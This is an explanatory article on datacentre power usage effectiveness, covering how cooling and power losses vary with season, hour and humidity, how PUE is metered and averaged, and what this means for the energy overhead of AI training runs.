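# How datacentre energy overhead varies by season and hour, and what that means for AI training

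## What is power usage effectiveness, and where does the overhead go?

A datacentre is a building that holds computers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the electricity the computers draw ends up as heat, and operators have to carry that heat outdoors around the clock or the machines overheat. The fans, pumps and refrigeration plant that do this use electricity of their own, and the transformers and backup batteries between the grid and the computers waste a little more. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, puts a number on the extra:

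PUE = (IT energy + overhead energy) / IT energy

IT energy is what the servers, storage and network equipment use. Overhead is the energy everything else on the site uses. If the computers use 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the PUE is 1.10, the operator buys 110 MWh, and the other 10 MWh goes to cooling, power losses and lights. A PUE of 1.0, the lowest possible value, would mean no overhead.

People express overhead as a share of either IT energy or total electricity, and the two are easy to confuse. In the example, overhead is 10% of IT energy (PUE minus 1) but about 9% of total electricity (10 divided by 110). The gap widens as PUE rises. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the average American PUE for 2024 at 1.45, which makes the overhead 45% of IT energy but 31% of all the electricity that datacentres used. The report estimates that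 total at 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7% of US consumption, so the overhead was roughly 60 terawatt-hours.

The ratio has fallen a long way. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* credits Malone and Belady with introducing it, and cites a 2007 figure of about 2.5 for the average company datacentre from the Uptime Institute, an industry research body. For American facilities serving AI equipment, Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports 1.09 for the company's large sites over the trailing twelve months, which cover every season, against an industry average of 1.56. Google describes that as about 84% less overhead per unit of computing, because overhead is the part of the ratio above 1, which is 0.09 for Google and 0.56 for the industry.

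All of these figures are averages over a year or so. Training a large AI model is one long computation that can last weeks or months, and the developer pays for the overhead during that time, which may fall in a cold February or an August heatwave.

### Following the heat outdoors

In most large datacentres, heat travels from the chips to the outside air through three loops of moving fluid. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, recommends following the heat from one loop to the next. Neighbouring loops meet at a heat exchanger, where heat passes from one fluid to the other, usually without the fluids mixing.

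The IT cooling loop runs through the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. In an air-cooled hall, fans and blowers push cool air into the front of the racks, and it comes out warm at the back. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps send treated water or a water-glycol mixture through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and have channels inside them. Many racks use liquid to cool the processors and air to cool everything else, so both fans and pumps draw power. The rack inlet temperature, which is the temperature of the air or liquid as it enters the racks, strongly affects the later stages of cooling. The usual recommended maximum for air is 80 °F (about 27 °C), while some liquid-cooled hardware accepts water at 45 °C.

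The primary cooling loop takes heat from the IT loop and carries it out of the computer hall, usually in chilled water that pumps circulate. With air-cooled racks, the heat exchanger is an air handler, in which fans blow the room's air across a coil of cold water. With liquid-cooled racks, it is a cooling distribution unit, where one liquid cools another. The primary water comes back warm, and in a conventional plant a chiller cools it again. A chiller works like a refrigerator. Its electric compressor pumps heat from a cold side (the evaporator) to a hot side (the condenser), and it has to work harder as the hot side gets hotter. Small datacentres often skip the chilled water and use air conditioners that circulate refrigerant directly, which also have compressors.

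The outdoor heat-rejection loop carries heat from the chiller's condenser to the outside air, using pumps to move the water and fans to move the air. The two main types of outdoor equipment are cooling towers and dry coolers. In a cooling tower, warm water falls as a spray while fans draw outside air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. A dry cooler keeps the water in a closed coil and blows outside air over the coil, so no water evaporates.

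Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) explain in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a US government manual, that a dry cooler's performance depends on the dry-bulb temperature and a cooling tower's on the wet-bulb temperature. The dry-bulb temperature is the ordinary air temperature, and the wet-bulb temperature is the lower temperature that evaporating water can reach in the same air. The difference between them is larger in drier air. When the air is 35 °C, the wet-bulb temperature is about 19 °C at 20% relative humidity and about 32 °C at 80%.

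Neither machine cools the water all the way to those temperatures, and engineers call the remaining gap the approach. Masanet's rule of thumb for a dry cooler is an approach of 5 °C, and Van Geet and Sickinger recommend a tower with an approach of 5 to 7 °F (roughly 3 to 4 °C). So on that 35 °C afternoon, a dry cooler can supply water at about 40 °C whatever the humidity, while a good tower can supply it at 22 or 23 °C in the dry air but only about 35 or 36 °C in the humid air.

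Whether that is cold enough depends on what the racks need. If it is, the operator can switch the chiller off and let the outdoor equipment cool the water by itself. This is free cooling. The name oversells it a little, since the fans and pumps still run, but the compressor does not. There are two common versions:

- Water-side free cooling uses the tower or dry cooler to do the chiller's job. Van Geet and Sickinger consider it best suited to climates where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55 °F (13 °C) for at least 3,000 hours a year, a guideline for conventional chilled-water plants.
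- Air-side free cooling brings filtered outside air straight into the hall, so that only fans are at work.

Free cooling can handle part of the heat load when its heat exchanger sits upstream of the chillers. The tower removes some of the heat, and the chillers remove the rest at reduced load. Some designs for hot-running hardware have no chiller or primary loop and connect the cold plates to a dry cooler. Masanet's example uses 45 °C water, which the dry cooler can supply as long as the outside air is no hotter than 40 °C.

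*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that "liquid-cooled" describes only how heat leaves the servers. A liquid-cooled hall may still use chillers and evaporative cooling towers to remove that heat from the building.

### Power losses, lights and the rest

Some energy is lost as heat before electricity reaches the racks. Power typically arrives from the utility at around 12,000 volts, and the transformers that reduce it to a few hundred volts or less give off heat. Most or all of the supply then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries or similar storage to keep the computers running during an outage, and through power distribution units that feed the individual racks. Some distribution units contain transformers of their own. When any of this equipment releases heat indoors, the cooling system uses more energy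 to remove it.

Van Geet and Sickinger put the efficiency of the most common type of UPS at 85 to 90% in the 1990s and 95% or more in 2023, with up to 99% in an "eco" mode that conditions the power less thoroughly. A 90% efficient UPS draws 111 kilowatt-hours to deliver 100, which adds 0.11 to PUE if all the IT load runs through it. At 95% it adds 0.05, and at 99% it adds 0.01.

Lighting, office equipment and the heaters that keep backup generators ready to start use little energy by comparison. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) assume that a very efficient site has a 99% efficient UPS, loses a further 0.5% in power distribution and uses 0.5% for lighting. Together these add 0.02 to the PUE, or 2 MWh for every 100 MWh of computing.

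Cooling is usually the larger part of the overhead, and the part that differs most between sites. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts it at about 7% of total electricity use at efficient hyperscale datacentres, the very large ones that cloud companies run, and over 30% at less efficient company datacentres. Much of that difference comes from design, which sets the baseline PUE that weather then raises or lowers. Van Geet and Sickinger compare two large facilities that one company ran in adjacent buildings, with the same weather and about the same computing load. In the one cooled by many separate air-conditioning units, just over a third of the electricity reached the computers, for a PUE of a little under 3. In the other, which had a central air-handling system, almost two thirds did, for a PUE of a little over 1.5.

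The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, has a supercomputing centre at the efficient end of the range. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Power Usage Effectiveness* has entries for lights and wall sockets, fans and pipe heaters on the outdoor cooling equipment, pumps for the indoor and tower water, and indoor air-handling fans. One small filter pump runs constantly at 2.67 kilowatts. The centre's annual PUE is 1.036, or 3.6 MWh of overhead per 100 MWh of computing. The list has no separate entry for transformer or UPS losses. A PUE that omits those losses would not be comparable with one that includes them, and whether they are included depends on where the operator puts the meters.

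### What the ratio leaves out

PUE measures the overhead of the building, not how much useful work the computers do with their energy, so an upgrade that saves electricity can make PUE worse. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a datacentre with 10,000 servers and 1.98 megawatts of cooling and power overhead. If each server draws 330 watts, the IT load is 3.30 megawatts and the PUE is 1.6. If better-built servers do the same work on 266 watts each and the overhead stays the same, the PUE rises to 1.74, even though the site's total power falls from 5.28 to 4.64 megawatts, a saving of 12%.

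Server fans cause a related problem because they move heat, as the fans in an air handler do, but count as IT load. Patterson and colleagues imagine three datacentres that run identical work. The one that moves all its air with server fans is likely to have the lowest PUE, the one that uses only building fans will have the highest, and the one that uses both will fall in between. These PUEs don't show which site uses the least electricity. Patterson and colleagues propose a similar ratio for the IT equipment, which divides the total energy it takes in by the energy that reaches the processors, memory and other computing parts. They then multiply this ratio by PUE. For Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, they estimated a ratio of 1.49 inside the cabinets and a PUE of 1.25, or 1.86 overall. Some of the component efficiencies behind the 1.49 are estimates from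 other machines, but on these figures more of Jaguar's overhead was inside the IT equipment, where PUE does not count it as overhead, than outside.

PUE can also be a misleading guide to choosing rack inlet temperature. Warmer water allows more free cooling and lowers PUE, but it also makes the servers draw more power. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest PUE does not always have the lowest total energy use.

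PUE also leaves out water use, which often rises when electricity use falls. A chiller that rejects its heat through a cooling tower generally uses less electricity than one with a dry cooler, but much more water. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. For liquid-cooled sites with evaporative heat rejection, Zhang and colleagues calculate values from 0.38 to 2.63, depending on climate and water temperature. At those values, the 100 MWh of computing in the earlier example would use between 38,000 and 263,000 litres.

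PUE also does not depend on where the electricity came from. A site on coal power and a site on hydropower can have the same PUE but very different emissions. Carbon usage effectiveness, which divides carbon dioxide emissions by IT energy, measures this difference. Plain PUE does not subtract energy the site reuses, for example by warming nearby offices with its waste heat, but Van Geet and Sickinger describe a version that does.

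For a given building and set of computers, the ratio changes from hour to hour with the weather and the computing load. Outdoor temperature and humidity determine how cool the towers or dry coolers can get the water, and so whether the chillers run and how hard. When the computers slow down, some of the overhead, like NLR's filter pump, stays the same, so it is divided by less IT energy and the ratio rises.

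## How is the ratio measured over an hour, a quarter and a year?

To calculate a PUE, an operator needs to know how much energy the whole site and the computers each used over the same period. The utility's meter usually supplies the first figure. The second takes more work, because electricity passes through several pieces of equipment between the site entrance and a server, and the operator has to decide at what point to count it as IT energy.

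### Where the meters sit

Each stage of power delivery to the racks loses a little energy as heat, so a meter closer to the racks reads less. Energy that passes through the IT meter counts as computing, and the rest of the site's energy counts as overhead. The Green Grid, the industry consortium that developed PUE as a standard measure, set out three levels of measurement that differ in where this meter goes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), the international standard for PUE, uses the same three levels but calls them categories.

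Suppose a site uses 120 MWh in total, of which its servers, storage and network equipment take in 100 MWh. Of the other 20 MWh, the UPS loses 5, the distribution units lose 2 and the wiring from those units to the servers loses 1. Cooling uses 11, and lighting and everything else together use 1.

| Category | Where the IT meter sits | IT energy it reads | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | Output of the UPS | 103 MWh | 1.17 |
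| 2 (intermediate) | Output of the distribution units | 101 MWh | 1.19 |
| 3 (advanced) | Input of the IT equipment | 100 MWh | 1.20 |

The electricity bill is the same in every row. A category 1 figure can fall further if the UPS also feeds equipment that does no computing. If 3 of the 11 MWh of cooling goes to fans powered through the UPS, the UPS meter reads 106 MWh and the PUE is 1.13. About a third of the overhead is then counted as IT load.

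ISO/IEC therefore recommends category 2 or 3 for any reported value of 1.15 or lower. Earlier US guidance was less strict. Energy Star's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2011) recommended metering at the distribution unit's output but accepted the UPS output as a minimum. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) gives the basic level as the minimum for the Better Buildings Challenge, a government efficiency programme.

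The second and current international edition came out in January 2026, replacing the one from 2016. Its European counterpart, EN 50600-4-2, also dates from 2016 and has the same three categories, according to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. Genorma's catalogue entry *EN 50600-4-2:2016* (2016) records an amendment in 2019 and a decision in December 2025 to revise the standard. The revision was still a draft in March 2026, when the Serbian standards body approved a project to adopt it, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 50600-4-2:2026* (2026).

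The meters also introduce error. ISO/IEC requires accuracy class 2 or better and recommends class 1, where the class number is roughly the permitted error in per cent. If the site meter reads 2% high and the IT meter 2% low, a true PUE of 1.10 comes out as 1.14, and with the errors reversed it comes out as 1.06. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely. A meter that reads high in January will probably read high in July too, so these errors distort a site's PUE more than they distort the change in PUE between seasons.

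Rounding also matters at very efficient sites. ISO/IEC asks for at least two decimal places, but rounding NLR's 1.036 to 1.04 makes the overhead look 11% larger than it is.

### What lies inside the boundary

The ratio depends on which energy falls inside the site boundary, and Google draws a wide one. It measures total power on the utility side of its substations, so its overhead includes losses in the substation transformers. It also counts losses in servers' power cords as overhead. Each site needs dozens or hundreds of meters because the wiring does not separate IT equipment from overhead. The substations that feed Google's servers also feed some of the air conditioners in the computer rooms, so the company measures those air conditioners separately and subtracts their electricity use from the IT figure. Some network equipment runs off the cooling plant's substations, and Google adds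 that equipment's use back to the IT figure.

Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, an older statement of these figures, gives an average PUE of 1.10 for all the company's datacentres and says Google could claim a PUE as low as 1.06 with narrower boundaries. The effect of the boundaries alone can't be worked out from these two figures, because the accompanying text ties the lower one to Google's best site, so some of the 40% difference in overhead is the difference between that site and the average.

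Purchased cooling is a larger potential omission. Some datacentres buy chilled water from a district network, and the electricity used to chill it appears on the supplier's bill. ISO/IEC requires the operator to measure the heat that the water carries away and convert it to electricity, using the supplier's ratio of electricity to cooling. In one of its examples, a site buys 50,000 cubic metres of water that arrives at 15 °C and leaves at 25 °C, removing about 580 MWh of heat. A supplier that uses 0.2 kWh of electricity per kWh of cooling would have used about 116 MWh to provide this. If the operator doesn't know the ratio, the standard sets it at 0.4, which gives 233 MWh.

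Almost all IT energy turns into heat, so a site that buys all its cooling adds about 0.2 or 0.4 to its PUE for cooling, depending on the ratio. The operator has to use a ratio from the same period as the PUE. A site that applied 0.4 all year would show almost no change in its cooling overhead between winter and summer, however much the efficiency of the supplier's chillers changed.

Reporting methods differ in how they treat fuel burned on site. ISO/IEC counts the electricity that an on-site generator produces and does not require the operator to measure the fuel, so the ratio leaves out the energy a gas turbine wastes as heat. Google's formula has a term for on-site fuels, including natural gas and fuel oil.

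Operators also choose which buildings to include. Google's average covers its large datacentres only once they reach stable operation. Its notes from 2008 describe two sites of the kind this rule excludes, which were still in commissioning, the testing period before full use. At times engineers ran every chiller and air mover at once to check that they worked, while few servers were in place, so overhead was high relative to the energy used for computing. The daily PUE swung widely and the quarterly average was high. In the next quarter, with testing mostly over and the weather cooler, the two sites recorded PUEs of 1.13 and 1.14.

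The rule does not remove the whole start-up penalty, since one recently qualified site had a PUE of 1.33 in the third quarter of 2009. But a developer that starts a training run in a new, half-filled building should still expect more overhead than the company's published average. Google also withholds a campus's annual PUE until it has a year of data, so for early 2026 it lists a London campus with a quarterly PUE of 1.26 and no annual figure.

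ISO/IEC forbids using PUE to compare different datacentres, partly because sites differ in local weather, how heavily their computers are used and how much backup equipment they keep. Companies compare anyway. The gap between Google's 1.09 and the industry's 1.56 is too wide for meter placement to explain, but a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two companies could easily come from the metering.

### From one moment to a whole year

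At any moment, PUE is the site's total power divided by its IT power, both in kilowatts. This value fluctuates. A chiller can start within the minute, and when servers suddenly get busier, IT power rises before the cooling plant responds to the extra heat, so the ratio can dip and then climb.

An hourly value is the kilowatt-hours the site used in an hour divided by those its computers used, which smooths out most of that variation. ISO/IEC lets existing sites without energy meters calculate the totals from power readings, as long as equipment logs them automatically at least every five minutes. Those sites must report the result as category 1.

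ISO/IEC uses the plain term PUE only for the ratio over a continuous twelve-month period and calls the ratio over any other period interim PUE. Google's quarterly figures are therefore interim PUEs, while its trailing twelve-month figures are PUEs. In Google's 2025 results, the quarterly average for all its sites ranged from 1.08 to 1.11, while the twelve-month average stayed at 1.09. A complete report names the site, the category and the last day of the period. ISO/IEC also recommends that operators report the underlying energy figures at least monthly on a rolling twelve-month basis, so that each new month replaces the same month of the previous year and the average always includes every season.

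Combining short periods into a longer one takes some care. Suppose a site uses 10 GWh of IT energy in winter at a PUE of 1.05, and 30 GWh in summer at 1.25. The simple mean of the two ratios is 1.15. The site's actual total, however, was 10.5 GWh in winter and 37.5 GWh in summer, or 48 GWh for 40 GWh of computing, which is a PUE of 1.20. In general:

PUE for the whole period = sum of (PUE × IT energy) for each part / sum of IT energy

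With the simple mean, the operator would estimate the overhead at 6 GWh when it was actually 8 GWh. The weights also have to be IT energy, because weighting by total energy counts the overhead twice and would give a ratio of 1.21.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a cluster uses 100 MWh in one hour at a PUE of 1.10 and only 20 MWh in another at 1.30, because the computers were mostly idle and some of the overhead did not fall with their load. The simple mean is 1.20, but the energy-weighted value is 1.13. Averaging the hourly ratios from a site with many idle hours will therefore overstate its overhead.

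Two other versions of the ratio cover part of a site or a site that does not exist yet. Partial PUE is the total energy used inside a chosen boundary divided by the IT energy used inside the same boundary. In the 120 MWh example, partial PUE is 111 divided by 100, or 1.11, for cooling alone and 1.08 for power losses. The overheads can be added together (0.11 for cooling, 0.08 for power losses and 0.01 for the rest make 0.20), so partial PUE is a convenient way to find which system causes a seasonal rise. A boundary can also be a place, such as one computer room.

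Designed PUE is a projection from a datacentre's design targets. If a company announces a PUE for a campus it hasn't built, the figure must be a designed PUE. Peak PUE compares power capacities rather than energy, and engineers use it to size a site for its worst conditions.

### Finding a real change beneath the weather

A twelve-month PUE reacts slowly. If a fault suddenly raises a site's overhead from 10% to 16% of IT energy, and the computing load stays steady, the twelve-month figure rises by only 0.005 a month. It reaches 1.115 after three months and 1.16 after a year. Daily PUE shows the change at once, but it also varies with outdoor temperature, so a warm week can look like a fault and a cool week can hide a real one.

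In *Incremental Change Detection Method For Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics*, Backhus and Kono (2023) of Hitachi propose a way to tell the two apart. Their method uses each day's PUE and outdoor air temperature. It first estimates how much PUE changes with temperature. For each day, it calculates how much both values have changed from a fixed number of days earlier, then fits a straight line to those changes.

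The slope of that line is the change in PUE per degree of warming, whatever the starting PUE. This helps because the method is trained on only two months of data. If someone adjusts the cooling settings during those months, a line through the raw values tilts, but the adjustment affects only the few differences that span it.

The method divides the data into 15-day windows. It fits the line to four windows, uses the next to set the limits of normal error, and tests the most recent. To predict a day's PUE, it starts from the average PUE and temperature of the last training window and moves along the line to that day's temperature. If those averages were 1.30 and 12 °C and the slope were 0.005 per degree, the predicted PUE for a 20 °C day would be 1.34. An actual PUE of 1.42 would leave an error of 0.08 that temperature does not account for.

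Whether 0.08 is large depends on the line's usual error. The method sets limits three standard deviations above and below the mean error in the fifth window, then blends them with the earlier limits, giving the new ones a weight of one tenth. It signals a change only when enough days in the test window, for example half, fall outside the limits, so a single unusual day does not trigger it.

Backhus and Kono tried this on 33 months of data from an air-cooled datacentre shared by several tenants. The electrical panels separate cooling from IT equipment but do not capture all the overhead, so the figures approximate a partial PUE for each of three groups of server rooms. To have a reference for scoring the method, Backhus and Kono plotted PUE against temperature and marked by hand the dates when the pattern shifted.

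| Server rooms | Changes marked by hand | Changes the method found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 7 (70%) | 1 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 1 |
| Group 3 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 0 |

The method found every change that Backhus and Kono considered major. The largest was in the first group, where PUE worsened in late October 2020 and did not recover until October 2021. They suspect the operator changed some settings and did not notice the effect. If so, an alert in the first few weeks could have prevented most of a year of extra overhead.

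Twenty changes is a small sample, though, and the people who marked them also designed the method, so the scores measure agreement with their own reading of the plots. For efficient datacentres, the larger problem is that the method fits a straight line. Backhus and Kono find that a straight line fits when the computing load is fairly constant and the site has no free cooling. With free cooling, the overhead stays low until the chillers start and then rises, so the fitted line needs a bend. The method also ignores computing load, so it could flag the start or end of a large training run as a change in efficiency. An alert shows that something other than temperature has changed, but the operator still has to find the cause.

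### What an open record contains

Backhus and Kono remark that detailed operating data from datacentres is hard to find in the literature. One public source is the record for NLR's supercomputing centre, which is in a building called the Energy Systems Integration Facility (ESIF). Clark and Strelka, in *NLR HPC Facility Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Data*, provide two time series, one of power readings and one from a weather station outside. Each row has a timestamp. The power file holds these readings, in kilowatts:

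| Field | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `it_power_kw` | IT equipment on the datacentre floor |
| `cooling_kw` | Fans and pipe heaters on the outdoor cooling equipment, and the pump that filters the tower water |
| `pump_kw` | Pumps for the indoor and tower water loops, and boost pumps for the indoor fan walls |
| `hvac_kw` | Fan walls, cooling units for the electrical rooms, and the unit that brings in fresh air |
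| `plug_and_light_kw` | Lights and sockets, and a heater on the standby generator |

The same file has a column for PUE and another for energy reuse effectiveness, which credits reused waste heat.

Despite its name, `cooling_kw` doesn't cover the whole cooling overhead. It includes the filter pump, but the other pumps and the indoor fans are in two other columns. The file has no field for losses in the UPS or transformers, which NLR's own list of overheads also omits, and it doesn't record which jobs the computers were running.

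Clark and Strelka's description omits the sampling interval and the dates covered, so a user has to read both from the timestamps. To get an hourly PUE, the user adds the four overhead columns to the IT column, sums the result over the hour and divides by the hour's sum of IT power. Averaging the supplied PUE column would bring back the weighting error, because it counts a quiet hour as much as a busy one.

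The weather file records relative humidity and temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. It doesn't include wet-bulb temperature, but a user can calculate it from those two readings and the local air pressure.

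## Why does the overhead rise with heat and humidity?

Most of the extra electricity a datacentre uses in hot weather goes to its chillers, which run for more hours and use more electricity for every unit of heat they remove. The fans on the outdoor equipment also speed up. Humid air makes cooling less efficient at sites that cool by evaporation.

### How hard the compressor works

A chiller's coefficient of performance, or COP, is the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses, so a chiller with a COP of 5 uses 20 kWh to remove 100 kWh of heat. Thermodynamics sets a ceiling on this ratio:

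ideal COP = Tc / (Th − Tc)

Tc is the temperature of the refrigerant in the evaporator, where it absorbs heat, and Th is its temperature in the condenser, where it releases heat. Both are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Engineers call the gap between them the lift. If the refrigerant evaporates at 10 °C and condenses at 30 °C, the ideal COP is 283 / 20, or about 14. If it condenses at 50 °C, the lift doubles and the ideal COP halves to about 7.

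The refrigerant can only give up its heat to water or air that is cooler than it is. On a hot day that water or air is warmer, so the refrigerant has to condense at a higher temperature. The compressor must therefore squeeze it to a higher pressure, which takes more electricity.

Real chillers fall well short of the ideal. The motor and compressor lose energy to friction and heat, and expanding the refrigerant through a valve wastes some of its pressure. The lift inside the machine is also larger than the difference between the two water temperatures outside it, because heat crosses each heat exchanger only if there is a temperature gap. As a round figure, a large chiller reaches about half the ideal COP. At that level, with the evaporator at 10 °C, each extra degree in the condenser adds about 0.7 kWh of electricity per 100 kWh of heat removed, so a rise of 10 degrees adds roughly 0.07 to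 the PUE of a site that relies on its chillers.

The type of chiller affects chiller power more than the city does. SPX Cooling quotes full-load figures from a study of a datacentre with a steady cooling load of 1,500 kW. For a chiller that sends its heat to a cooling tower, they work out to a COP of about 8.2 in Denver and 7.6 in Phoenix. For an air-cooled chiller, which blows outdoor air over its own condenser, the COPs are about 2.8 and 2.6. Moving from Denver to Phoenix raises chiller power by 7% in both cases, while switching from a tower to air cooling almost triples it. SPX makes cooling towers, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the direction of the gap follows from the formula.

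### Why towers follow one temperature and dry coolers another

The gap between the outdoor temperature and the temperature of the cooled water is called the approach. It exists because heat flows more slowly as two temperatures get closer. Closing it completely would take an infinitely large coil or tower, so designers stop at the size beyond which a bigger one would not pay for itself.

A dry cooler loses heat only by warming the air that passes over its coil, so it cannot cool water below the air's dry-bulb temperature. A cooling tower also loses heat through evaporation. Each litre of water that evaporates carries off about 0.68 kWh, which can cool the remaining water below the temperature of the air. The warmer air then heats the water, and at the wet-bulb temperature this heating balances the cooling from evaporation. Damp air takes up less vapour, so the balance comes at a higher temperature.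 In fully saturated air the wet-bulb and dry-bulb temperatures are equal, so a tower can cool water no further than a dry cooler can.

The table shows how this affects the overhead. The calculations assume an approach of 5 °C for the dry cooler and 4 °C for the tower, refrigerant that condenses 7 °C above the temperature of the water the cooler or tower supplies, an evaporator at 10 °C, a chiller with half the ideal COP, and 1.05 kWh of heat for each kWh of computing.

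| Outside air | Equipment | Water supplied | Condensing temperature | Chiller COP | Chiller's addition to PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 20% humidity | Tower | 23 °C | 30 °C | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| 35 °C, 80% humidity | Tower | 36 °C | 43 °C | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| 35 °C, any humidity | Dry cooler | 40 °C | 47 °C | 3.8 | 0.27 |
| 20 °C, same moisture as the first row | Tower | 17 °C | 24 °C | 10.1 | 0.10 |
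| 20 °C, any humidity | Dry cooler | 25 °C | 32 °C | 6.4 | 0.16 |

The tower's advantage is large in dry air and almost gone in humid air. It also makes for a steadier day. If the moisture in the air stays the same while the temperature falls from 35 °C in the afternoon to 20 °C at night, the wet-bulb temperature falls by only about 6 degrees, from 19 to 13 °C. The chiller with the dry cooler therefore swings by 0.11 between night and afternoon, and the one with the tower by less than 0.05. (The tower's night-time figure is a little generous, because real chillers can't take full advantage of a very small lift.)

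*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulation of Tampa, Florida. It compares a warm-water plant, which uses a dry cooler and an air-cooled chiller for the heat that stays in the room, with a conventional plant that uses a water-cooled chiller. The warm-water plant has the higher PUE in 785 hours of the year, all of them cool and dry, with the computers at a quarter of capacity. The wet-bulb temperature averages 12.3 °C in those hours, when the water-cooled chiller is most efficient. The difference in PUE never exceeds 0.023.

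Fans also use more power in hot weather. Suppose warm water enters a dry cooler at 50 °C. Outside air at 30 °C can warm by at most 20 degrees as it passes through, and air at 40 °C by at most 10, so the hotter air has to flow at least twice as fast to carry the same heat. Mokkapati and Das (2026), in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?*, treat fan power as roughly proportional to the cube of airflow over much of the range, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times the power.

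When the air is hot enough, a dry cooler can't cool the water sufficiently at any fan speed. Mokkapati and Das model one that has to supply water at 41.7 °C, warm enough for many AI racks, with no chiller behind it. It can cool water to within 1.1 °C of the air temperature at best, so it fails once the air passes 40.6 °C. In Tucson, it fails at the temperature the city exceeds for 0.4% of the year, or about 35 hours. In Phoenix and Las Vegas, it fails even at the milder temperatures they exceed for 2% of the year, because the modelled equipment couldn't bring the water close enough to the air temperature.

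### The threshold where free cooling ends

Free cooling removes the chiller's whole contribution at once. Take an illustrative site whose fans, pumps, power losses and lights add a fixed 0.08 to the PUE. Its cooling system removes 1.05 kWh of heat per kWh of computing, slightly more than the computers produce because the UPS and indoor fans give off heat as well. The chiller has a COP of 6:

PUE without the chiller = 1 + 0.08 = 1.08

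PUE with the chiller = 1 + 0.08 + 1.05 / 6 ≈ 1.26

A one-degree rise outside can move the site from free cooling at 1.08 to chillers at 1.255, which more than triples its overhead. On a day with 14 hours of free cooling, 10 hours of chiller use and a steady computing load, the average is (14 × 1.08 + 10 × 1.255) / 24, or about 1.15.

The overhead therefore varies most within days that cross the threshold. To compare three kinds of day, suppose the chiller's COP on a hot day is 7 before dawn and 5 in the afternoon.

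| Day | Chiller hours | Lowest PUE | Highest PUE | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Mild | 10 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 0.18 |
| Hot | 24 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 0.06 |

The hot day's overhead has the highest average but is fairly steady. In a climate with cold winters and hot summers, days like the one in the middle row cluster in spring and autumn, so developers can gain the most from shifting flexible computing into low-overhead hours in those seasons.

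In practice the overhead often rises gradually instead of in one step, because free cooling can take part of the heat load. If water comes back from the computer hall at 30 °C and has to return at 20 °C, a tower that can cool it to 25 °C removes half the heat. The chiller removes the other half and adds about 0.09 to the PUE instead of 0.175, for a total of 1.17. A chiller also tends to be more efficient just above the threshold, where the lift is small, than at the day's peak.

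The threshold for full free cooling is the water temperature the computers need, minus the approach of the outdoor equipment and of any heat exchanger in between. Hardware that accepts warmer water raises the threshold, possibly above any temperature the local weather reaches.

### Modelling a year, hour by hour

Annual averages of temperature are a poor guide to annual PUE, because two cities with the same average can spend very different numbers of hours above the threshold. Engineers instead repeat the calculation for each of the year's 8,760 hours. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, has a worked example for a datacentre with air handlers and an air-cooled chiller, and most such models go through much the same steps:

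1. Take the dry-bulb temperature and humidity for every hour, and calculate the wet-bulb temperature from them. The usual source is a "typical meteorological year", a file of hourly weather that represents normal conditions at one place.
2. Work out the heat to remove, which is the IT load plus the power losses and fan heat released indoors.
3. Compare the weather with the temperature the computers need, and choose free cooling, partial free cooling or the chiller.
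4. Calculate the power of the fans, pumps and tower, and divide the chiller's share of the heat by its COP in that hour.
5. Add everything to the IT load to get the hour's total. Sum the totals over the year and divide by the year's IT energy.

Step 3 has the most influence on the result. *Psychrometric Bin Analysis* sorts a typical year's hours into seven cooling strategies by temperature and humidity, and a set of slides from NREL (2024; now NLR) has energy figures for a similar classification. The slides give the energy needed to supply one ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat) for a year at one location. A refrigeration unit with a COP of 3 that never used outside air would need 10,270 kWh. The table groups the seven strategies into three and covers both the narrow range of server air conditions that ASHRAE recommends and the wider range it allows.

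| Cooling method | Hours, recommended range | Energy | Hours, allowable range | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, alone or with evaporation | 51 | 24 kWh | 6 | 4 kWh |
| Evaporation, alone or with outside air | 6,925 | 515 kWh | 2,166 | 156 kWh |
| Outside air without evaporation | 1,784 | 0 | 6,588 | 0 |

The saving is 95% with the recommended range and 98% with the allowable one. These percentages somewhat overstate the saving. The zeros in the last row show that the energy column leaves out the fans that bring in outside air, and fans account for a good part of the cooling overhead at an efficient site.

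Some models simplify step 4. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* simulates a site in Michigan that uses outside air until either the dry-bulb temperature or the relative humidity passes a limit, and then starts a water-cooled chiller. Each mode has one fixed PUE, taken from the low and high ends of a published range. This accounts for how many hours the chiller runs but not for how much more electricity it uses at 35 °C than at 28 °C, so it understates the overhead in the worst hours relative to ordinary ones.

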